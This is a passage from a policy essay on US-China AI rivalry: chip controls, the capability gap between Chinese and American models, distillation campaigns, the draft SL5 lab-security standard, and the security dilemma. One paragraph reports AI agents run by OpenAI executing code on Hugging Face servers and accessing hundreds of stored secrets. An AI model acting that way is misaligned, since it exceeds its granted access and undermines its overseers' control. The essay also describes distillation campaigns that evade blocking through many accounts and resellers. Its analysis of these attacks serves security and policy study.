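| Chinese firms supply half of equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips | 2020 |
| Chinese firms supply 30% of equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips | 2025 |
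| China makes its own immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines | 2025 |
| China makes its own EUV machines | 2030 |

A 2006 plan had also called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Allen doesn't deny that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies more determined, but he argues that a lack of determination was no longer holding them back by 2022, because the government was already spending about as much as the industry could usefully absorb. Chinese toolmakers were short of expertise and good components, and the new rules made both harder to get.

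Allen's data on research spending fit this argument. Spending by the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers rose very quickly after 2015, but the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, growth should have accelerated. Allen acknowledges that growth may have slowed because Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines and so bought fewer Chinese ones for a while. The data also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be among the biggest spenders.

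Allen also points to industries where the United States imposed no controls. China came to dominate solar panels and the machines that make them, and its electric car industry grew quickly with help from Tesla, whose Shanghai factory trained local suppliers and workers. Open trade didn't stop China from building these industries. But these products are much simpler than chipmaking machines, so they don't show how quickly Chinese toolmakers would have advanced with free access to American parts.

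Allen tests the idea that selling a technology discourages a rival from developing it by imagining that the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines. China would buy them, take them apart to study them, and go on funding its own shipyards, because it would never trust the offer to last. Allen admits the example is extreme. Ordinary companies do stop developing things they can buy cheaply, but he argues that governments keep developing technology they consider vital to their security, as China did with satellite navigation while GPS was free.

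Allen wrote before most of the reported rise in the domestic equipment share. That rise is hard to explain as steady progress on a 2015 plan, because the plan had missed its targets for years. The evidence therefore supports the first argument in the case of equipment for older chips, where China had the skills and needed customers. Allen's argument is stronger for the most advanced equipment, where China has wanted independence for at least as long but still has little to sell.

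### What happened when American chips became available again

When the United States began to allow H200 sales to China in January 2026, the Chinese government restricted the imports itself. It reportedly told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and planned a cap on the number of advanced chips they could import. This suggests that China had reasons to build its own AI chips besides being unable to buy American ones.

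By July 2026 Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a temporary way to ease a shortage of chips for training models, with self-sufficiency still the goal. That month Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

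The first H200 deliveries to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent came in August. Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of them had to stay outside mainland China. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If Alibaba's Zhenwu chip is as fast as the H20, that stockpile could do about 40 times as much arithmetic as all the Zhenwu chips Alibaba had reportedly delivered.

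Chinese technology companies wanted the American chips, but their government held the companies back from buying them. The protected market for Chinese chips therefore no longer depended on American controls. Beijing was willing to give up a great deal of computing power in the short term to preserve that market.

This is strong evidence that renewed sales would not persuade China to stop building its own chips, and it supports Allen's prediction that no American policy would. But it doesn't show that China would have behaved the same way if the controls had never existed. The United States had already reversed itself several times, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules again, so Chinese officials had good reason to treat the H200 offer as temporary. Past controls may have created a distrust that later sales can't remove. If so, the controls increased China's effort to build its own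 chips, and lifting them would not undo the increase.

The test is also limited because so few chips reached the mainland that Chinese chipmakers never faced real competition from them. If Beijing had approved the 600,000 chips, some Chinese customers might well have cancelled domestic orders.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to nearly zero by the time it resumed small shipments, as Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*. American controls caused much of this loss, but Beijing's restrictions have also contributed since early 2026.

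Toolmakers kept growing in China, at least until 2024, thanks to stockpiling and to legal sales of equipment for older chips. Several told CSIS that they would have grown much more if Chinese customers had not been removing American machines from their production lines. Some customers also asked suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

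Allen found that some early controls moved manufacturing work out of the United States, a loss that American toolmakers' accounts don't show because the companies kept their sales. These controls applied only to goods shipped from American soil, so companies could avoid them legally by expanding in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and the United States gained little security. In 2016 the three big American toolmakers sold about $1.10 worth of equipment in China for every dollar's worth shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1 to 1, which implies that about two-thirds of their Chinese sales came from factories outside the United States.

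CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, tests the common worry that lost Chinese revenue leaves American companies with less money for research and so weakens the American lead. Among 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries, those affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68% more on research in the two years after the controls than in the two years before. Unaffected companies spent 27% more.

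The controls almost certainly didn't cause the difference. They targeted AI chips and the equipment to make them, and demand for both rose sharply after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The affected companies were by definition those selling to the fastest-growing part of the industry, so the unaffected ones are a poor baseline. Schumacher gives this explanation too. His results show that research budgets grew despite the controls, but the budgets might have grown more with Chinese sales.

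Research on other industries suggests that such costs are real, though a boom can hide them. Schumacher cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of American export controls since 1997, which found that affected suppliers lost stock market value, bank loans, profits and jobs. The rule on overseas data centres may spread the costs to other countries. In November 2026, Asian operators were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times.

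### How far behind Chinese AI models are in late 2026

The chip controls are meant to limit what China can do with AI, so the ability of Chinese models is a more direct measure of their effect than factory equipment. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. For each open model, he looked for the first day a closed model had reached the same score on a single index of test scores.

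The leading open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release.

Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every set of tests reflects the period when it was written, so a single set can mislead when used to compare models from several periods.

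The gap may soon grow. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with its plans told The Business Times that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the end of 2026. American labs' measures against distillation had already delayed that model, and the new rule could push its release to early 2027 or later.

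Longer intervals between releases would widen the average gap. A rough estimate assumes that each new Moonshot model starts 64 days behind, as the last one did, and that the gap then grows by a day every day until the next release. With a release every six months, the average gap is about 64 + 91 = 155 days, or five months. With a release every year, it is 64 + 183 = 247 days, or eight months. Other Chinese labs could narrow the gap by releasing models in between, but a chip shortage could also make each new model start further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

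### Why a small gap doesn't show that the controls failed

The offset depends on where China would have been without the controls, and the current gap doesn't reveal that. Suppose that the controls would have put Chinese models 12 months behind if China had not responded at all, and that they are actually 3 months behind. China has regained 9 months. The table gives the offset under different assumptions about the position of Chinese models if the United States had never restricted chips:

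| Position without controls | Months the controls denied | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months ahead | 15 | 60% |
| Level | 12 | 75% |
| 3 months behind | 9 | 100% |

The same 3-month gap is therefore consistent with controls that were fairly useful and with controls that achieved nothing. Chips also aren't the only thing that matters. Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford, yet its open model Ergo was 177 days behind in December 2026 and trailed Moonshot's model by about three months.

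Chinese labs made up part of the lost time by training many of their models on American chips, which they rented abroad, bought before a rule took effect or obtained through smugglers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the companies had long relied on tactics the United States was now blocking. While those tactics worked, the small gap was evidence that the controls had holes, but little evidence of whether Chinese chips could replace American ones. Better enforcement could reverse the gains that came from using American chips, but it can't take away what Chinese engineers have learned to build.

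Chinese labs have also learned to manage with fewer chips. On 23 November 2026, with its larger model delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. A lab that is short of computing power gains more from using it efficiently, so the controls probably encouraged this kind of work, although American labs also have strong commercial reasons to pursue it.

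Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. A lab needs chips both to train a model and to run it for every user and automated task. Two countries with equally good models could differ tenfold in how much work those models do for their companies, scientists and armed forces. Raschka notes that a comparison of public models also misses any stronger ones that labs haven't released.

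## AI labs since 2024: restricted access, distillation and attempted theft

Chip controls limit how many models Chinese companies can train and run, but protecting what American labs have already developed is mostly up to the labs. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. The main American accusations since then have been about distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities from its answers. Someone could still have stolen weights without the public hearing of it, because neither the thief nor the lab has much reason to announce it.

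### What the labs have restricted

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to their models in China. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking requests from China to its API, the interface that lets outside software query its models. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners come from China or another excluded country.

The labs have also hidden more of what their models write. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and this text is especially useful for distillation because it shows another model how to reach an answer. OpenAI has hidden the full text from users since it released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Google at first showed users the full reasoning of its Gemini models but soon stopped, probably for fear of distillation, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a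 February 2026 Interconnects article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Outside researchers also lost access to Gemini's reasoning text, which some early work on reasoning had relied on.

The labs have promised less about protecting weights. In 2024 Google DeepMind published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4 and admitted that it was at level 0. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed this out that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4, including a limit on how fast data can leave its servers. Anthropic said these protections were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

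An incident in 2026 suggests that the labs' security still needs much improvement. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that AI agents run by OpenAI executed code on 41 servers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and access keys). A lab whose own agents can get that far is unlikely to be close to SL5, the security level that should plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

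### What the draft SL5 standard requires

RAND described SL5 in 2024 as a list of measures, some of which nobody had built. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn that list into a standard that labs could follow. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), covers the parts that a lab must plan years ahead. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though their involvement doesn't commit either company to anything.

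Under the draft, all work on protected models stays on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit in smaller enclaves within it, and a physical limit on outgoing data should make it impossible to copy them out even if every other defence fails. Each enclave must fit within one building or campus. Larger transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted drives, so a lab might not be able to train one model across several distant data centres.

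The buildings would resemble the ones where governments handle their most secret intelligence. They would have no wireless devices, almost no windows, and shielding to block radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. Visitors would enter one at a time through two interlocking doors. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels could enter unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

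Today's chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to keep their memory separate and to check the code they run, so an attacker who controls that processor may get past these protections. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also treats tamper-proof hardware for holding weights as something still to be designed and built.

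Companies may be unable to close some of the gaps themselves. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. They also say that no one can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has doctored. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security, and the top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence would complement tighter security, since a rival that expects punishment has less reason to respond by spying more. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI labs, but only a government can supply a deterrence strategy.

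### What SL5 would cost in time, speed and staff

The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029, two to three years after the draft, to switch to SL5 within six months. The draft is meant mainly for labs close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. So even if the plan succeeds, some labs may reach SL5 slightly after they automate AI research.

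Keeping one secure area open around the clock with the required two cleared people inside takes 2 × 168 = 336 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that is more than eight full-time employees, not counting holiday cover, and they also have to escort everyone who lacks the clearance. The most trusted staff would have to accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving, which will put off some of the people a lab most wants to hire.

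Researchers would also work more slowly. Inside the enclaves, nobody may write and run code interactively, and every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs. The draft allows quicker experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, but some safety research, such as studying a model's internal workings, needs direct access to the weights and would have to follow the stricter rules.

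Nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be. Aschenbrenner uses 10% as an illustration and argues that the United States would be better off advancing at 90% of its speed with an advantage over China than at full speed with everything stolen at once. That comparison assumes the worst case without security. A fairer test is whether tighter security slows the rival more than it slows the lab.

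Suppose that a lab works at 90% speed for two years. It completes 21.6 months' worth of research, a loss of 2.4 months. If the rival's response cancels two-thirds of the benefit, as in the example that introduced the offset, hardening must initially deny the rival more than 7.2 months just to preserve the lab's lead:

7.2 × (1 − 2/3) = 2.4 months

Stolen weights might well save a rival that much if the model can do AI research, but not if competitors will match the model within a few months. It therefore makes sense for a lab to reserve the most expensive measures for its best models. The draft does this by letting each lab decide which models are capable enough to need SL5.

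### The distillation campaigns reported in early 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others had tried to distil their models. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

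DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges with Claude, or less than 1%. Moonshot had over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. The three companies used about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. An ordinary programmer could easily make that many requests, so a lab can't find a campaign like this just by looking for unusually busy customers.

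Lambert estimates in the Interconnects article that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model he helped build, came to 20 billion. He thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

The US government took up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the accusation in an April memo. The administration planned to share information with the labs and help them coordinate their defences, according to ASIS International. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

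### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed accusation so far, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI.

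The advisory also reports that the companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and that their software automatically switches to another route when a lab blocks one. MiniMax redirected its requests to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). If this is right, the companies can offset close to 100% of the effect of blocking any single account or reseller. The labs would have to close most of the routes at about the same time, which is why the agencies want competing labs to share what they know.

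The agencies also recommend quietly giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers. A company that doesn't realise its training data is poor has no reason to look for another route, as it would if it knew it had been blocked. Similarly, German physicists who wrongly believed that graphite would not work had no reason to spy for the right answer. But the agencies' advice is public, and they say the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they receive. Honest heavy users may now also wonder whether they are getting the model they paid for.

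DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that Beijing also accused the United States of double standards and threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Two months earlier, the commerce ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

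The advisory contains some errors. It lists the models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period given. The 18 entries for Moonshot include a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and two names for the same Google model. Anthropic had described some of the campaigns in February, which supports the claim that they took place, but the errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

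The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Scale alone can't establish that, because a company could send a lab's models millions of queries and still make most of its progress through its own research. SecureWorld notes that the advisory contains no direct evidence for its statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

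### How much distillation explains

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to trace a model's abilities to distillation. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company had trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Other AI experts quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

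Lambert agrees about the dates, and writes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 but could help later models. In September, the agencies nevertheless repeated the claim about Fable 5. The claim could be true if Moonshot had access to Fable 5 before the public release or added some of its answers at the very end of training. Moonshot could also have distilled older Claude models, as Anthropic had reported in February, and the employee's joke has no bearing on that.

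Current training methods also limit what distillation can do. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Another model's answers are useful for fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the model mostly has to learn from its own attempts. Labs now get much more of their improvement from reinforcement learning than they used to.

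In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) concludes that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese labs very much. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model without any example answers, though the results were less polished and took more computing. American labs get many of their examples by paying doctors, mathematicians and other experts to write them. China has plenty of these experts too, and its labs probably use American models instead because that is much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent labs most because big technology companies have more data of their own.

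Lambert and Beren have both trained models, and Beren says his company distils other models. They know how the method works, but they may also want it to stay acceptable. Some evidence points the other way. The American labs' measures against distillation reportedly delayed Z.AI's large model, which suggests that at least one leading Chinese lab could not quickly replace what it had been getting from distillation.

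Distillation probably saves Chinese labs some months and a lot of money, especially when they enter a field where American models are far ahead. If American labs stopped it, Chinese companies would at first make up little of the loss, then more as they paid experts to write examples. This would give them a domestic source of training data that no American company could cut off, much as Chinese toolmakers found customers when foreign machines became harder to get.

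Distillation looks very hard to stop completely. A lab can refuse suspicious customers, but its honest customers also hold large collections of its models' answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying conversations with the models from third parties as an elusive route, even where direct attacks may be simple to stop.

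### Insider theft and the warnings of November 2026

The best-known criminal case against an AI company's employee concerns documents rather than model weights. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested Ding Linwei, a Google engineer, in 2024 and accused him of taking 2,000 pages of confidential material on AI and the company's supercomputers after a Chinese firm had offered him a job. Aschenbrenner dates the theft to 2022 and 2023, before most of the hardening described above. The case is therefore no evidence that tighter security provokes spying, but it does show that a valuable target attracts insiders even when security is loose.

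Documents like these describe how to build and run the systems that train AI, and Chinese AI companies have the engineers and chips to use them. An employee can carry 2,000 pages out on almost any device. Caps on outgoing data help protect model weights but would do little to stop such a small file.

In November 2026, American officials warned that China was mobilising government agencies, private companies and ordinary citizens to obtain AI and chip technology. The Korea Daily, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports a European intelligence agency's estimate that China's intelligence and security services employ about 600,000 people. That number includes the police ministry and military intelligence as well as the main spy agency, so it is of very little use for estimating how many of them target AI labs.

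Britain's security service, MI5, had given a more specific warning in September. It said that a research institution linked to China had paid for academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the results to Chinese intelligence. More than 100 researchers may have helped without knowing it. The warning does not show that the practice grew after the leading AI labs tightened their security. Spies may have turned to universities because they are easier to approach than the labs, but China would have reasons to collect academic research even if the labs had no security.

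### Did hardening increase the attempts?

The main public events fall in this order:

| Date | Hardening and official action | Reported attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | | Google engineer allegedly takes documents |
| July 2024 | OpenAI blocks requests from China | |
| September 2024 | OpenAI hides its first reasoning model's full reasoning | |
| Late 2024 | | DeepSeek's campaign under way |
| May 2025 | Anthropic tightens protection of weights | |
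| Mid-2025 | | Moonshot's campaign under way |
| September 2025 | Anthropic extends its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad | |
| Late 2025 | | Campaigns by Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun |
| February–April 2026 | Labs' disclosures, draft SL5 standard, White House memo | StepFun's campaign continues into early 2026 |
| By mid-2026 | | Z.AI extracts billions of tokens |
| September 2026 | Joint advisory recommends new defences | |

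DeepSeek's campaign appeared within months of OpenAI's restrictions, but the timing doesn't show whether the restrictions provoked it. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from the day it released the model, which was the first of its kind and much better at mathematics and programming than earlier ones. Either the secrecy or the model's abilities could have prompted the campaign.

MiniMax quickly switched its target when Anthropic released a better Claude model, which suggests that a model's value matters more. Lambert similarly argues in the Interconnects article that Claude had become much more useful to distill by early 2026 because it was unusually good at long tasks with software tools. Chip shortages gave Chinese labs another reason to distill, since a company that can't buy enough chips can pay to use an American lab's instead. American chip controls may therefore have increased distillation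 more than anything the labs did.

Tighter restrictions did change how the companies got access. Before a lab bans a country's companies, they can sign up under their own names, and one that trains on the model's answers is a customer breaking the terms of use. After the ban, it has to disguise itself to send the same queries, so its account counts as fraudulent. Part of the rise in fraudulent accounts therefore comes from this change and could happen without any increase in distillation.

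Detection has almost certainly improved too. Three competing labs published their findings in the same month, and the US government then described campaigns from more than a year earlier. Which attempts become public depends on when a lab starts looking and whether it chooses to disclose what it finds. The apparent growth from one campaign in 2024 to six companies in 2026 is therefore nearly useless as a measure of the trend.

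The labs probably have the data to determine whether tighter security provokes more distillation attempts. They could count suspicious queries in the weeks before and after adding a defence, and compare the change with that at a competitor whose defences stayed the same. When Google hid Gemini's reasoning, for example, a jump in attempts to extract it would show that distillers were reacting to the defence, while a move to other companies' models would show that they had switched targets. The labs have not published such figures. On the available evidence, more valuable models and better detection explain most of the increase in reported attempts, while tighter security mainly explains why distillers disguise their activity.

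### Aschenbrenner's argument for hardening now

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that American labs were close to giving their secrets away. He wrote that they compared their security with that of other technology start-ups, although they believed they were building the most powerful weapon America had ever had. He thought algorithmic insights needed protection first because the labs were already developing the key ones. In his view, an insight could be worth a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power, whereas he guessed that chip export controls raised China's computing costs about threefold.

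He wrote that once a rival such as China understands what advanced AI means for military power, it will "pay any cost to infiltrate the AI labs". He imagined it spending billions of dollars, deploying thousands of spies and even launching commando raids. A rival already making that much effort could hardly spy more in response to better security, so there would be little backlash to offset the gains.

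However, a low offset does not mean that hardening works. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Only something like a government project could bring its chances down to single digits. The table uses invented percentages to show the difference, and assumes as before that stolen weights would save the rival 12 months:

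| Rival's effort and lab's response | Chance of theft before hardening | After hardening | After extra spying | Months denied in the end | Offset from spying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate effort, ordinary hardening | 60% | 20% | 30% | 3.6 | 25% |
| Maximum effort, private crash programme | 90% | 60% | 60% | 3.6 | 0% |
| Maximum effort, government project | 90% | 5% | 5% | 10.2 | 0% |

The rival loses the same number of months in the first two cases, although it responds in only one of them. A lab's gain depends on how well its defences work against the effort the rival will actually make.

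Aschenbrenner did not think China was making a maximum effort yet. He called this the "saving grace", because American security only had to stay ahead of Chinese spying as it grew. But it also weakens the idea that tighter security can't provoke a rival, because a rival that is still holding back can increase its effort, and may do so when its usual methods stop working.

### Has China begun to pay any cost?

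China does not seem to have put AI above every other goal in 2026. To protect its own chip industry, Beijing left about 600,000 American H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of military power within a few years would probably have let them in. The campaigns described in the advisory were also fairly cheap. Companies bought access to models already on sale, and the agencies did not accuse the Chinese state of directing the campaigns.

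Spying on the labs may be more intense than this suggests, since a good operation leaves no public trace. Intelligence agencies can also act before political leaders grasp what a technology means. Soviet spies were collecting detailed reports on the American bomb before Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to start his crash programme. That history supports Aschenbrenner's belief that a demonstration will affect how hard a rival tries far more than secrecy will. It also suggests that spying and home investment can start years apart, so a rival might already be spying nearly as much as it can while investing far less than it could.

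Even a government willing to spend any amount has a limited number of skilled people. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run only a handful of top-priority operations a year, so they must choose their targets. If all the leading American labs reached SL4, China could not send a thousand specialists against each of them. But hardening only one lab might just send the same specialists to a competitor with similar models and weaker defences. Aschenbrenner expects individual labs to hold back from security that slows them down, because they would lose ground to competitors, which makes uneven protection likely.

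In June 2024 he also predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and he called this the most likely way for China to remain competitive. That period has now ended, and China has remained competitive, with its best open models a few months behind the best public American ones. But there is little public evidence that stolen insights were the reason. OpenAI kept the details of its first reasoning model secret, yet DeepSeek published a method for training such models four months after its release. DeepSeek may have had inside information, or its researchers may have worked the method out once they knew that it was possible. If rivals can rediscover a breakthrough that quickly, even perfect secrecy would have gained OpenAI only months.

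The next generation of models may be a harder test of his argument. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to earn more from using their best models for their own research than from selling access to them. If a lab kept such a model to itself, rivals could no longer distill it, because there would be no answers to buy. Chinese companies would lose a cheap and fairly safe way to learn from American AI, and would have to either do the research themselves or steal the weights. Labs that plan to withhold their best models should therefore strengthen protection of the weights first, since rivals will have the most reason to steal them once access is cut off.

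## The security dilemma and the argument for leaving AI projects within rivals' reach

Tighter security that keeps rivals from copying a model can also keep them from knowing what it can do. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov correctly inferred that there were secret atomic bomb projects when Western journals stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, but a rival that has to guess can also guess wrong, and may then race harder or attack. Some researchers therefore argue that rival governments should be able to watch, and even sabotage, one another's AI projects.

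### How defensive steps can alarm a rival

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). No higher authority protects states from one another, so each one arms in case another attacks. The others can't be sure the new weapons are only for defence, so they arm too, and the first state ends up no safer. This can happen even if nobody wants a war. Herz thought the problem was as old as human society and that the nuclear standoff was its most extreme form.

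Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why the dilemma is sometimes severe and sometimes mild. It depends partly on whether defending is easier than attacking. If it is, a state can protect itself with a modest force that frightens nobody. If attacking is easier, even a peaceful state has a reason to strike first. It also matters whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't cross a border, for example, while a tank division can either guard one or invade. Together these two variables produce four possible worlds:

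| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive steps look alike | The most dangerous world: states arm heavily and may strike first | States are suspicious, but can protect themselves without threatening others much |
| Defensive and offensive steps look different | States get some warning of aggression, but a purely defensive force may not protect them | The safest world: states can protect themselves and show that they mean no harm |

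Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) applies this theory to hacking. He argues that states break into one another's networks even when they have no plans to attack. A serious cyberattack takes a long time to prepare, so a government that wants to be able to strike back in a crisis has to get into the rival's systems beforehand. Breaking in also lets it learn what the rival is planning. The American NSA, for instance, broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using, and what it found there helped it protect American networks.

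A victim that discovers an intruder usually can't tell what the intruder wants. A Chinese agency inside an American AI lab might be checking the lab's progress, copying the weights or preparing to ruin a training run. All three begin with the same break-in, so the lab has to assume the worst. Spying on labs therefore belongs in the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds, at least while the labs' defences are weak.

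### What lab security hides and what it protects

Hardening can alarm a rival by hiding the lab's progress or by protecting a project the rival fears, even though it seems to belong in the safest world because a lab can't use a cap on outgoing data to attack anyone. If China believed an American lab was building something that would make China defenceless, it would see the lab's security as part of the threat.

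How much a rival loses depends on the measure:

| Measure | Stops theft of weights? | Hides progress? | Protects against sabotage or attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Largely | Very little | No |
| Isolated network | Largely | Partly, by keeping hackers out | Against hackers, but not missiles |
| Compartments and soundproof rooms | Only a little | Yes | Only a little |
| Single guarded campus | Helps | No, satellites can see it | No, it makes a better target |
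| Underground data centre | No | Partly | Yes, to some extent |

A rival that only wants to avoid being surprised needs to see the project and perhaps be able to stop it, but doesn't need a copy of the model. The measures that best prevent copying often leave the project visible and easy to bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that extreme security would probably concentrate a country's AI project in a few places, making it more vulnerable to a single military attack. The single-campus enclaves in the draft SL5 standard would have this weakness.

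### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

Missile defence is the classic case of a protective measure that threatens a rival. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin found it perverse to limit systems that save lives, unlike offensive missiles, which kill people.

An example with invented numbers shows what worried McNamara. Two states have 1,000 missiles each, and one also has 100 interceptors that never miss. If its rival fires everything, 900 missiles get through, so the interceptors are almost useless. But if the state with the interceptors strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival can fire back only 100, and the interceptors stop them all. A defence that does little for a peaceful state could therefore let an aggressor escape retaliation. The rival can't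 be sure which kind of state it faces, so it builds more missiles.

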